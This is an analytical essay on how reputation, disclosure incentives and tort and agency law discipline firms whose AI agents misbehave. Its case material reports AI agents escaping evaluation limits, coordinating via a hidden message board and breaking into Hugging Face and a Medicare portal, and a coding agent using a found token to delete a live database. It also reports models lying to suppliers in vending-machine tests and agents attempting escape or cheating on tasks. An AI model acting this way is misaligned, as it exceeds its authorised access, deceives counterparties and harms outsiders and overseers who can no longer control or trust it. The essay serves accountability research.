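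Even when identifiers work, they can help attackers pick out valuable targets, and less anonymity may deter whistleblowers. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues do not recommend identity binding for every use of agents.

### The container and its contents

Hu and colleagues object that even a perfect identifier would name an agent whose parts can change. Those parts are a model, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), a set of permitted tools, a memory, the program that connects them, and the text the agent is currently working on. They compare a reputation score for such an agent to a credit score for a person with dissociative identity disorder, because the score belongs to a name that may cover several quite different ways of behaving.

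An operator could exploit this by running a purchasing agent honestly for a year on an expensive model, then switching to a cheaper one and keeping the five-star rating. The difference between GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol in the vending-machine test suggests that a switch made purely to save money could make an honest agent dishonest.

One fix is to tie an agent's identity to its configuration. The operator would log the model version, instructions and tools, and compute a digital fingerprint from them, a short code that changes whenever any of them does. A new fingerprint would start a new record. Hadfield and colleagues propose an "agent bill of materials" that would list the models behind an agent, the evaluations they have undergone and the company that provides the agent. Chan and colleagues want certificates that the issuer can revoke, but leave open when a change to the agent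 should lead to revocation and how an outsider could check that a certificate belongs to the agent they are dealing with.

It is hard to decide how much the fingerprint should cover. The café chain may adjust its instructions every week, and the agent's memory changes with every conversation, so a fingerprint that covers everything would change too often for any agent to earn a reputation. But if the fingerprint leaves out the instructions, the chain can tell its agent to invent quotes without changing the fingerprint. Someone also has to confirm that the fingerprint matches the agent that is running.

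The objection is a good reason not to trust an agent based on its own ratings, but it matters much less when the aim is to hold the firm responsible. If the café chain changes its model and the new one lies, the supplier can stop trusting the chain without knowing what changed. The configuration matters more when the chain and Anthropic blame each other. A log of the model and instructions in use at the time would help show whether the lying began with Anthropic's new model or with the chain's new instructions.

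### Who knew what, and when

The victim of the July break-in noticed it before the responsible company did. The timeline below combines Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's August technical report, and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. | |
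| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a security evaluation, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop. | |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shut it down. Evaluations resume on 7 July. | |
| 11–13 July | Its agents break into Hugging Face. | |
| 16 July | It asks Hugging Face whether OpenAI has been affected. | It announces an intrusion by AI agents and says that it doesn't know which model powered them. |
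| 19 July | It detects suspicious activity in its own systems and begins to investigate. | |
| 20 July | It asks for help in cancelling some exposed credentials, and realises that its own agents were responsible. | It replies that it has already cancelled them, and learns whose agents they were. |
| 21 July | It tells the public. | |
| 26 August | It publishes its technical report. | |

Hugging Face used an AI model to reconstruct the intruders' actions within hours, but couldn't tell whose agents they were. It suspected either a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or an open-weight model with no restrictions. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI named itself as the source five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, who might eventually have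 found the source, but the link to OpenAI came from a conversation between the two companies about cancelling credentials.

OpenAI does not seem to have been hiding anything on 16 July, when it asked Hugging Face whether it was itself a victim. But it had been receiving warnings since May, and it concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. In early July, its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another. A company can therefore have most of the evidence about its agents and still be slow to recognise what they have done.

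Outsiders also had to wait for a full account. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, saying the company was still investigating. As late as 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's detailed report with OpenAI's short list. Hugging Face also had difficulty with attribution. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it issued a correction on 30 July, clarifying that the maintainers of the security test OpenAI was running had no part in the deployment, and that an unknown third party had set up an outside system involved in the incident.

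On 26 August two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis alongside OpenAI's own 37-page report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warnings of May, 27 June and 5 July came before that period, and OpenAI discovered the break-in after it. Outsiders therefore depend largely on OpenAI's report to learn what the company knew and how it responded.

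In a second case, OpenAI's agents gained access in June 2026 to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August, but the Australian government did not hear of it until 10 September. Hugging Face had noticed its intruders itself. If the Australian government had no other sign of the access, it relied on OpenAI to learn of the harm, link it to an agent and link the agent to a firm.

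### Reasons not to look

A firm must decide how hard to look for misconduct and, if it discovers some before anyone else does, whether to tell people. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of being sued discourages AI developers from investigating or disclosing the risks of their models.

Bad test results can damage a company's reputation even if nobody sues. In a lawsuit, the results can also help the plaintiff prove that the model caused the injury and that the company knew about the danger. Proof that the company knew exposes it to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as punishment. The company can present its testing as evidence of care, but the plaintiff's lawyers can use the same documents against it. Ramakrishnan notes that this pattern is familiar from lawsuits over toxic substances.

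He expects the problem to be worse for AI. Regulators can require car and chemical manufacturers to report dangers, but he finds no comparable regime for AI developers, although California and New York now require them to adopt safety protocols against some serious harms. Developers also employ most of the people who understand the newest models, so if they don't investigate a danger, perhaps nobody will.

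This complicates the earlier argument about reputation, which treated *q* as fixed. A firm with a valuable reputation has a reason to take more care, but also to make misconduct harder to discover, since either reduces its expected loss.

Suppose the bookkeeping company finds out that its agents have falsified some clients' accounts. Telling the clients would cost it $20,000 in lost business. If it keeps quiet, the clients have a one in ten chance of finding out anyway, at the same cost to the company, so the expected cost of silence is only $2,000. The company may do even better if it never checks, because then nobody can prove that it knew.

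Firms sometimes disclose misconduct themselves. For example, OpenAI told the public about the July break-in one day after recognising the agents as its own. A firm has less reason to keep misconduct secret when the victim is already investigating, or when a cover-up would do more damage than the original misconduct. Neither consideration matters much if the victim has noticed nothing.

### Making firms look and tell

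Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer that harms someone pay more than the victim's loss if it did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. This would cover firms that choose not to look for harm, whereas a duty to report known incidents would not.

But the penalty might have to be very large. The bookkeeping company is no worse off telling its clients only if silence also costs it $20,000 on average. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, discovery must cost $200,000, so the extra penalty has to be $180,000, more than the $100,000 the whole company was worth. If the chance were one in two, an extra $20,000 would be enough. Penalties for silence therefore work much better when outsiders have a good chance of discovering misconduct themselves.

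Regulators can also reduce fines for firms that report themselves. If concealed violations come to light one time in ten, a firm that would be fined $20,000 if caught will report itself if doing so cuts the fine to $2,000 or less. At $2,000, the discount gets the facts to the victim without weakening or strengthening the deterrent, because a firm that kept quiet would face the same expected fine. But the discount applies only to the fine. Regulators can't stop clients from leaving a firm that confesses to falsifying their accounts.

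Outside investigators can directly raise the chance that misconduct is discovered. Ramakrishnan suggests that developers that harm someone without having employed credible independent investigators should pay extra damages, and that their directors should be personally liable if the harm is catastrophic. But he is wary of how independent such investigators are now. Former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the organisations that test models, and some of these founders probably still own shares in those companies. The organisations also need the companies' permission to access the models, so they have reason not to upset the companies.

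Outside checking can fail badly. Chan and colleagues report that the website certifier TRUSTe, later called TrustARC, claimed to verify websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study they cite found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, perhaps because a meaningless certificate is most useful to sites that could not earn a real one.

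Regular reporting would make it harder for developers to keep quiet about individual incidents. Hadfield and colleagues propose "model deployment cards", which developers might publish every quarter, with figures on escape attempts, cheating on tasks and collusion between agents. Developers already have most of this information, and Hadfield and colleagues hope that once one company publishes it, others will feel pressure to follow. But unless everyone uses the same definitions and someone checks the figures, a company that counts incidents carefully will look worse than one that hardly counts them.

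Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to the liability rules can fully overcome developers' incentive not to investigate. He concludes that the law must require them to investigate, and must give independent parties the power to check that they have done so before anyone is hurt.

### Blame that falls on the whole industry

People may blame someone even when they can't identify the firm responsible. For five days in July, readers of Hugging Face's disclosure knew only that AI agents had broken in. A business that became more cautious about AI agents that week would have bought less from careful developers as well as from OpenAI.

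*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) explains such shared reputations by imperfect information about individuals. When people can see only some of what a member of a group has done, they judge him partly on that and partly on how others like him have behaved. They would have no need to judge him by the group if they could see everything each member had done, and no member would have a reason to protect the group's name if they could see nothing.

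In Tirole's model, people repeatedly decide whether to trust a member of a group with a task in which he could cheat. Some members never cheat, some always do, and the rest weigh the gain from cheating against the trust they might lose. People sometimes find out that a member has cheated before, and the more often he has cheated, the more likely they are to find out.

A single bad period can then have permanent effects. Members who cheated during it have damaged their records, so they gain less by reforming. New members have clean records, but people can't tell that they are new and suspect them too. If the suspicion lasts long enough, the newcomers also gain too little from honesty, so they cheat, and the next generation faces the same suspicion. A brief crackdown does not restore trust, because that takes a minimum number of honest periods. Tirole presents this as an example, not a general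 law. If it carries over to AI, customers may not pay extra for a start-up's honest agents in the year after a scandal, because they can't tell that those agents are more honest than other firms'.

Shared blame also encourages free-riding, because a careless firm bears only part of the loss it causes. Suppose five developers of equal size share the blame for an incident that costs them a total of $100 million in business, and that $30 million of extra care by one of them would have prevented it. Spending the $30 million would be worthwhile for the five as a group, but the developer that could have prevented the incident loses only $20 million, so it won't spend the money.

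But a shared reputation can sometimes improve incentives. Neeman, Öry and Yu (2016), in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, study two firms that sell under one name to customers who remember only the last two results. A firm trading alone may stop making an effort once a bad result marks it as incompetent. Under a shared name, customers can't be sure which firm failed, so good work can still win them back. They find that this benefit can outweigh free-riding in industries where quality control is the main concern and firms start with a low reputation. But it requires firms that don't care too much about the future, whereas the threat to a firm's own name works best on patient firms. Patient firms that share a name have more to gain by relying on each other's later efforts.

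Tirole also considers how a car maker protects its brand when buyers don't know who built their car. The company can see which workers do bad work and dismiss them. AI developers can't dismiss a careless competitor, but they can try to make sure the public knows which company was at fault. Fortune reported that AI executives pressed OpenAI in July to release more details. They may have had other motives, but a fuller account would also have helped customers distinguish the executives' companies from OpenAI.

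## Lost business as a penalty

In the earlier examples, the bookkeeping company lost its whole value if clients caught it being careless. Real companies usually survive a scandal with fewer customers or on worse terms, so the size of the loss matters as well as the chance of being caught. Economists have estimated such losses for banks, manufacturers and polluters, and the estimates vary widely with the kind of misconduct and whom it harmed.

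If the cup supplier discovers the false quote and withdraws the café chain's discount, the reputational penalty includes the lost discount but not any damages the chain pays him. Much of the penalty consists of orders that customers never place. Nobody can count these directly, so researchers estimate the penalty from share prices, which reflect the profits investors expect a company to make.

### Estimating the penalty from share prices

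An event study measures how far a company's shares move when news comes out, after allowing for the movement of the whole market. Suppose a company worth $100 billion admits that its agents took money from clients' accounts, and its shares fall by 6.5% over three days. If the market fell by 1% over the same days, and the company's shares typically move 1.5 times as far as the market, they would have fallen by about 1.5% anyway. The news accounts for the other 5%, or $5 billion.

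The company will have to pay some of that $5 billion to other people. If investors expect $0.5 billion in fines, $0.8 billion in compensation and $0.2 billion in repairs, the reputational penalty is

5 − 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.2 = $3.5 billion.

Because the penalty is whatever remains, it also includes costs that have little to do with trust. Managers may spend months on the investigation, and investors may expect stricter regulation. If the misconduct was profitable, the penalty also includes the profits that the company gives up by stopping.

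### Accounting fraud

Some of the largest estimates are for companies that falsified their accounts. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 cases of financial misrepresentation in which US federal authorities took action between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out.

Part of that fall merely corrects for the false accounts. In an example from Karpoff and colleagues, a company has $100 of assets on its books and investors value it at 1.5 times that, or $150. If managers overstate the assets by $10, its market value rises to $165. When the truth comes out, the value falls back to $150 even if nobody thinks any worse of the company. Karpoff and colleagues estimated this correction from the assets that companies later wrote off. They chose a method that probably overstates the correction,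 to avoid exaggerating the reputational penalty.

The 384 companies with enough data lost a total of $152.5 billion. Fines and settlements of shareholder lawsuits made up $13.6 billion of this, and the correction $37.4 billion. The remaining $101.5 billion, two-thirds of the total, is the estimated reputational penalty, about seven and a half times the legal penalties. In the same proportions, the company in the example would lose the $15 by which it had inflated its value plus another $46, only about $5 of it in legal penalties.

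A few huge cases dominate these totals. The average loss was nearly $400 million per company, but the median was only $21 million. Karpoff and colleagues define reputation broadly, so their figure includes higher borrowing costs, managers' time and the cost of new controls as well as lost sales. But 190 of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so the estimate misses some of their shareholders' losses.

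The study covers only companies that the authorities caught. Karpoff and colleagues roughly estimate the chance of detection at 40%, by comparing the number of enforcement actions with the number of companies that restated their accounts. At that rate, the extra $3.08 that a caught company loses for each dollar of inflated value becomes an expected loss of $1.24. If the authorities caught only one company in ten, the expected loss would be $0.31. The true rate may well be below 40%, because a fraud that nobody discovers leads to neither an enforcement action nor a restatement.

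### Financial misconduct in Britain

News of an American fraud often comes out in stages over several years. Karpoff and colleagues added up the share-price falls at each stage, but rumours and unrelated news can distort such a total. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoids much of this problem by studying Britain, where regulators at the time normally said nothing until they had finished a case and set the penalty. Shareholders there hardly ever sued afterwards, so investors learned about the misconduct and its legal cost on the same day.

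Armour and colleagues began with 341 announcements from January 2001 to January 2011 and kept the 83 that concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They narrowed these to 40 by removing cases in which the news had leaked, the compensation was uncertain or something else might have moved the share price.

In 26 of the cases, the company had harmed its customers or investors. For example, Abbey Life, a subsidiary of Lloyds bank, had mis-sold savings policies meant to pay off people's mortgages. It paid a £1 million fine and £140 million in compensation. In the other 14, the company had harmed third parties. For instance, Royal Bank of Scotland had broken the rules against money laundering, and Deutsche Bank had traded in a way that moved the share price of another company, Scania.

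The table gives the average results as percentages of each company's market value.

| | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to third parties (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in market value over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
| Change beyond fine and compensation | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Companies that had harmed customers or investors lost 2.31% of their value on top of what they had to pay. Companies that had harmed third parties suffered no measurable reputational penalty, and their small gain could easily be chance. They paid slightly larger fines relative to their size, so lighter treatment by the regulator doesn't explain the difference.

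Armour and colleagues describe reputational losses as nearly nine times the size of fines. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss averaged 1.41% of market value and the fine 0.15%. Fines and compensation together averaged 0.27%, which lowers the ratio to about five.

Armour and colleagues did not find that shares fell further after mis-selling, which brings in money, than after failures such as carrying out customers' orders late. This suggests that the fall in value was not simply the profit that companies gave up when they stopped misbehaving. Armour and colleagues also found no sign that companies with larger fines suffered larger reputational penalties.

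These results matter for the earlier condition for when care pays, *c* ≤ *q* × δ × V, which assumed that a firm loses everything if others detect a lapse and trace it to the firm. If it loses only a share *s* of its value, the condition becomes

*c* ≤ *q* × δ × *s* × V.

The bookkeeping company was worth $100,000, faced a one in ten chance of detection and had a discount factor of 0.9, so it would spend up to $9,000 × *s* a year on care. Care that cost $6,000 was worthwhile when *s* was 1, but not when *s* was below two-thirds.

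In the American fraud cases, the reputational penalty was very roughly a quarter of a company's value (two-thirds of 38%). At that rate, the bookkeeping company would spend at most about $2,250, and at the British figure of 2.31%, about $200. These percentages come from other industries and may not fit a small software business, but they suggest that the threat of losing customers can be far weaker than the simple model implies.

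### Why harm to strangers costs less

Customers can protect themselves by leaving. Someone who learns that his bank mis-sold savings policies has reason to fear that it will cheat him next. If he learns that the bank failed to stop money laundering, he may disapprove, but his own account is no worse. Victims of the launderers' crimes who never banked there have no business to withdraw.

Pollution cases are a larger set in which much of the harm falls on outsiders. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost a significant amount of market value when they broke environmental laws, but that the loss was similar in size to their legal penalties, leaving little that could be a reputational penalty. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study's sample contained 478 violations between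 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* and got the same result. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and again no significant reputational penalty on average.

The pattern appears in two countries and in two quite different kinds of misconduct. But the British evidence on third parties comes from only 14 cases, and its margin of error allows for an average reputational loss of nearly 2%. Share-price reactions to the two kinds of harm differ by a statistically significant amount, so some gap probably exists, though its size is uncertain.

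The evidence about customers is also thinner than it looks, because both studies of financial misconduct include harm to investors. When a company falsifies its accounts, it deceives the investors who set its share price, and their distrust lowers the price at once. Customers of an AI company may react less strongly. Still, the accounting study by Karpoff and colleagues cites earlier research that found reputational losses after false advertising, product recalls and air disasters, all of which harm or endanger customers.

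Estimates of reputational losses also depend on which cases researchers include. Armour and colleagues report that a study of corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017) found smaller losses than most earlier work, and suggest that the study may have included less serious cases.

A VoxEU column on the British study concludes that regulators should penalize harm to third parties much more heavily than harm to customers or investors. When companies in the study harmed third parties, regulators fined them only 0.19% of their market value, and the companies didn't lose a measurable amount of business, which would have added to the deterrent.

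### Customers and strangers of an AI company

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies a similar distinction to developers of the most advanced AI. Product accidents harm a product's buyers, as when a bookkeeping agent loses its client's money, while non-product accidents harm outsiders, as when an agent breaks into a stranger's network. Trout argues that market forces add to the pressure from liability when a product harms its buyers, but provide too little discipline against catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders.

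Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, and recommends requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks. His employer might gain from such a rule, although he says it did not fund the research. The British and environmental studies independently support the distinction itself.

An AI agent's lie can harm someone who trades with its operator but has no dealings with its developer. The cup supplier trades with the café chain but not with Anthropic, so his anger can reduce Anthropic's revenue only if he harms the chain and the chain then blames Claude.

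The chain may not want a more honest agent. In the first example, lying to the supplier saved $1,000 but put $7,200 of future goodwill at risk. If the supplier discovers one lie in ten, the expected loss is $720, so a chain that considers only money gains by lying. A developer that trained its agents to stop lying might then lose this customer to a rival. If the supplier discovers half of all lies, the expected loss rises to $3,600, and the same chain has good reason to pay more for an honest agent. Anthropic's commercial incentive to protect the supplier therefore depends on how often suppliers catch its customers' agents lying.

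But harm to a stranger can also warn customers about their own risks. An agent that ignores its limits while attacking a stranger might also ignore them inside a customer's systems. A chain that discovers its agent lying to suppliers may wonder whether the agent's reports to head office are true. By contrast, a bank's failure to stop money laundering is weak evidence that it will mis-sell savings policies, because different staff and controls are involved. AI developers may therefore lose more business over harm to outsiders than banks and polluters did.

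How much business a developer loses after an incident depends on whether customers think the same thing could happen to them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation that called for hacking. A business that uses an OpenAI model to answer customers' emails could reasonably treat this as weak evidence about its own agent. It might worry more about OpenAI's failure to understand earlier warnings, since a company that overlooks trouble in its own tests may also overlook it in a customer's systems.

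### What the 2026 break-ins cost OpenAI

OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange in the summer of 2026, so they had no daily market price that could fall when the company admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. Private investors put a value on such a company when they buy new shares, but these purchases may be months apart. In the meantime the company may have released new models and signed large contracts, and the new valuation reflects those as well as the incident.

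A listed parent company may be no easier to study. If AI agents account for 5% of a large technology company's value and a scandal destroys a tenth of that business, the company's shares should fall by 0.5%. In the British study, the average fall across 26 cases of harm to customers or investors had a standard error of about 1.2%, so researchers couldn't distinguish a 0.5% fall after a single incident from ordinary share price movements. They would need many similar incidents, and the AI industry has had few.

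To estimate the penalty, we have to know how much business OpenAI would have won without the break-in. Revenue alone is a poor measure of this, because it could grow strongly after July even if the break-in lost the company business. If a developer's annual revenue rises from $20 billion to $36 billion but would otherwise have reached $40 billion, the incident has cost it $4 billion that year, despite 80% growth.

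Comparing the growth of the developer responsible for the break-in with that of its rivals might help show how much business it lost. If they had all been growing at the same rate and only that developer slowed down, lost trust would be a plausible explanation. But the break-in may have made customers wary of every developer's agents. All the developers would then grow more slowly, and the comparison would miss much of the damage. A new model released in the same month could also hide the effect.

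Lost business can be slow to reduce a developer's revenue. A customer with an annual contract may decide in July to leave but keep paying until the following spring. A break-in may also attract some buyers by showing how capable the agents are, so the developer's total revenue could rise even as it loses cautious customers, such as hospitals.

The break-ins described earlier, at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, harmed outsiders rather than users of OpenAI's products. Past experience with banks and polluters therefore suggests that OpenAI would lose a modest amount of business. This is only an inference from other industries, and OpenAI could lose more if its agents stole from the companies that pay for them.

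### Customers who stay anyway

A customer can trust a developer less and still keep buying from it. Suppose the café chain has connected Claude to its ordering system, and moving to another model would cost $30,000 in new software and testing. After an incident, the chain expects staying with Claude to cost an extra $10,000 a year in mistakes and supervision. If it plans only two years ahead, staying costs $20,000, which is less than switching, so Anthropic keeps the chain's business even though the chain trusts it less.

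Switching costs vary widely between customers. A company that uses a model only to summarise documents can often replace it with small changes to its software, while one that has spent a year writing instructions, connecting tools and training staff has much more to redo. Prospective customers have made no such investment, so an incident may cost a developer more in sales it never makes than in customers who leave. Counting only departures would then underestimate the penalty.

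The threat of lost business also depends on customers having a better alternative. In the vending-machine tests, both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, so a buyer who left one developer over such lies might encounter them again with the other. When only a few companies can supply a sufficiently capable model, each can lose some of its customers' trust without losing many customers.

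These conditions don't always leave a firm with less to lose. A developer whose customers find it hard to leave can charge them more, which makes its name and customer relationships more valuable. This raises V in the condition for care, which counteracts the lower *s*. The loss can still fall. If captive customers double the developer's value from $100 million to $200 million, but an incident now destroys a tenth of that value instead of half, the loss drops from $50 million to $20 million and the developer has less reason to be careful.

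Trout describes AI companies as racing to capture market share, which he thinks distorts their research spending. Switching costs intensify the race. If customers tend to stay with the first developer they choose, a developer that spends an extra month on testing may permanently lose customers, while an incident after customers have joined may drive few of them away. The developer can then gain more by releasing an agent early than by making it safer, even if it cares about its reputation.

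### The chance to repair a name

A firm may also win back the trust it has lost. In October 2017, Kobe Steel, a Japanese company more than a century old, admitted falsifying quality data on metal sold to customers including Boeing and Toyota. Its chief executive resigned the following March, and other executives stepped down as the company tried to restore its reputation. Darr (2018) recounts the case in a *University Research* report on work by Thomas Rietz, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, and his co-authors.

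Rietz helped develop the model, discussed earlier, in which the chance to reform a company can make an owner less careful beforehand. He and his co-authors also tested the idea in a laboratory market with one company and three periods. Either the owner or a professional manager ran the company. Whoever ran it could spend money on quality or keep it, and only that person knew how well the company's oversight worked.

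According to Rietz, people in a laboratory game were more likely to cheat when they could reform the company's reputation, and the problem was worse when owners managed the company themselves. The game leaves out most of what happens in a real scandal, including lawsuits and press coverage, but the model also predicts that owners will be more tempted.

Suppose a lapse would destroy the bookkeeping company's $100,000 value, but spending $40,000 on an apology, advertising and new controls would fully restore it. The company then has at most $40,000 at stake. Using the earlier figures for detection and discounting, its expected loss is $3,600, which is less than the $6,000 cost of care, so taking care is worthwhile only if repair would cost at least about $67,000.

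Repair can still benefit customers. If the $40,000 pays for controls that work, clients will be safer afterwards, and if they would never trust the company again, it would have no reason to install them. It is less clear that spending on publicity benefits customers. Rietz and his co-authors found that buyers did not pay the prices fully rational buyers would have paid, so they expect companies to spend heavily on public relations and advertising to shape what buyers believe. They regard this spending as an addition to effective oversight, not a replacement for it.

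AI developers can appear reformed unusually easily, by withdrawing the model that misbehaved and releasing another under a new name. The new model may be better, but a buyer can't tell from the name. If customers wait for independent tests before they return, the developer has to pay for a real improvement, which gives it more reason to avoid another incident.

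## Liability, and the limit of what a firm can pay

Someone who does no business with a firm can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere, but may be able to sue if the firm's agent harms them. In the British study, companies that harmed third parties lost no measurable amount of business. For such harm, damages and fines may be nearly the only penalties a firm faces.

Damages fit easily into the earlier condition for when care pays. If L is the sum the firm would have to pay, the condition becomes

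*c* ≤ *q* × (δ × *s* × V + L).

Suppose the bookkeeping company's agents might delete a stranger's data, and its own clients wouldn't mind, so *s* is zero. Without liability, the right-hand side is zero, and the company gains nothing by preventing the deletion. If the company would owe the stranger $80,000, and the stranger has a one in ten chance of tracing the deletion to the company and winning in court, the company expects to lose $8,000, so care that costs $6,000 is worthwhile.

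### One deletion under three rules

A client asks his bookkeeping company to free some space in his online storage. The company gives the job to an agent it built on an outside developer's model. The agent can't delete the largest folder, so it searches the client's old emails, finds a password and uses it to delete everything in an account it takes to be his. The account belongs to a wedding photographer, who once sent the client the password so he could download some pictures. She has never dealt with the bookkeeping company or the developer. She loses work worth $80,000 and her family photographs.

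*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar case from April 2026. A Cursor coding agent powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential problem at PocketOS, a small maker of software for car rental businesses. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Unlike the photographer, PocketOS was using the agent itself, so it could at least take its business elsewhere.

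The photographer might sue for negligence. A firm is negligent if it owed someone a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused an injury that the law recognises. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that US companies owe a duty not to harm the person or property of anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. The photographer could argue that the bookkeeping company should have required a person to approve deletions, and that the developer should have trained its model not to use passwords nobody had given it. Each firm could reply that it took reasonable care, or that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

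Product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, often without proof that anyone was careless. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list three kinds of defect in US law: a bad design, a fault in manufacture and an inadequate warning. Courts judging a design often ask whether a safer one was available, which is close to asking whether the maker took care. In 2024, van der Merwe and co-authors found little case law on whether software is a product, and the most common answer seemed to be that it is one only when it forms part of a physical object.

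Vicarious liability makes a principal liable for wrongs its agent commits while working for it, even if the principal was careful. If a human assistant had used the password, the bookkeeping company would have to pay. A company usually isn't liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, and courts decide which relationship exists by looking at the contract and at how much control the company had. The bookkeeping company looks like an employer because it chose the agent's tools and instructions, while the developer does not because the agent wasn't working for it.

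| | If both firms were careless | If both firms took reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Either firm, or both | Nobody, so the photographer bears the loss |
| Product liability, if the model was defective | Usually the developer | Usually the developer |
| Vicarious liability, if the deletion counts as a wrong | The bookkeeping company | The bookkeeping company |

Lawyers and economists often want whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply to pay for it. Suppose each operator could prevent such deletions by spending $1,000 on an approval step, and the developer could prevent them all by spending $3 million on retraining. With 1,000 operators, the approval steps cost $1 million in total, which is cheaper than retraining. With 10,000 operators they cost $10 million, so the developer should do the retraining. Gabison and Xian add that users may be unable to spot a defect in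 an agent or change how it works, but that developers can't anticipate every way people will use their models.

The developer and the bookkeeping company can also divide the damages by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's new terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The photographer never agreed to those terms, so they can't stop her from suing the developer. But if the bookkeeping company must then repay the developer, the developer has less reason to retrain its model, unless operators refuse to buy on such terms.

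### Negligence with a malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with some changes, as the main rule for developers of general-purpose models, partly because a developer's work can greatly benefit people who never pay for it. Suppose a model would bring society $100 million in benefits, of which the developer earns $30 million, and would do $50 million of harm despite reasonable care. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $20 million by releasing the model, so it would withhold it, even though the release would leave society $50 million better off. Under negligence, a careful developer would pay nothing for the harm, so it would release the model.

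The victims then bear the $50 million themselves. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. If a model benefits outsiders, he argues, the government can reward the developer with grants or tax credits. He also thinks that a negligence rule gives developers no reason to invent better safeguards, since it requires only established safety practices. The choice between the two rules matters for agents because much of their misconduct may belong to the control gap, the misconduct that remains after a firm has taken reasonable care. Victims bear the losses from that misconduct unless the firm is strictly liable.

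US courts seem unlikely to adopt Weil's rule on their own. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that under current law, courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers if judges think AI is socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*).

The photographer would struggle to prove negligence without knowing how the developer trained its model. Ramakrishnan would therefore add a malfunction rule, which courts already use for defective products. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people may expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the firm was careless. Using somebody else's password to empty her account would surely qualify. The law professor Anat Lior made a similar point to Axios, saying that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a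 court can reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data.

A rule about evidence can change how much a firm spends on care. Suppose the photographer has a one in ten chance of tracing the deletion to the bookkeeping company and, if she does, a 50% chance of winning. The company expects to pay $4,000, so it won't spend $6,000 on prevention. If the malfunction rule raised her chance of winning to 80%, the company would expect to pay $6,400 and would spend the $6,000.

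Ramakrishnan also wants courts to widen the duty of care, so that people can recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. This might help the cup supplier, who lost money because the café chain's agent lied to him, but who suffered no physical injury or property damage.

### Borrowing from the law of agency

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) takes a different approach. It draws on the common law of agency, which governs people who act for others, and on the economic theory of principals and agents. Both deal with a principal who hands a task to an agent and can't watch every step. The agent knows more than the principal, has discretion about how to do the job and may not be loyal.

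Kolt's example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves unclear whether the agent may use any website, whether it must tell the user what it is doing, and whether it may hire other agents. Lawyers have long dealt with such questions about human agents. In the photographer's case, a court could ask what authority the bookkeeping company gave its agent by telling it to free some space.

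Agency law also gives her grounds to sue other than vicarious liability. Gabison and Xian explain that a principal can be negligent in choosing an agent or in supervising it. The bookkeeping company may have picked an untested model because it was cheap, or let the agent work all night unsupervised. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, Gabison and Xian think negligent supervision is more likely to fit than negligent selection.

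But Kolt doubts that principals can control AI agents the way they usually control human ones, by offering rewards, monitoring the work and punishing disloyalty. AI agents make decisions that people can't easily interpret, at a speed and scale that make monitoring hard. The problem is worse for a myopic agent, because a later reward or punishment gives it no reason to behave. Kolt concludes that society needs new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and to assign liability for what they do.

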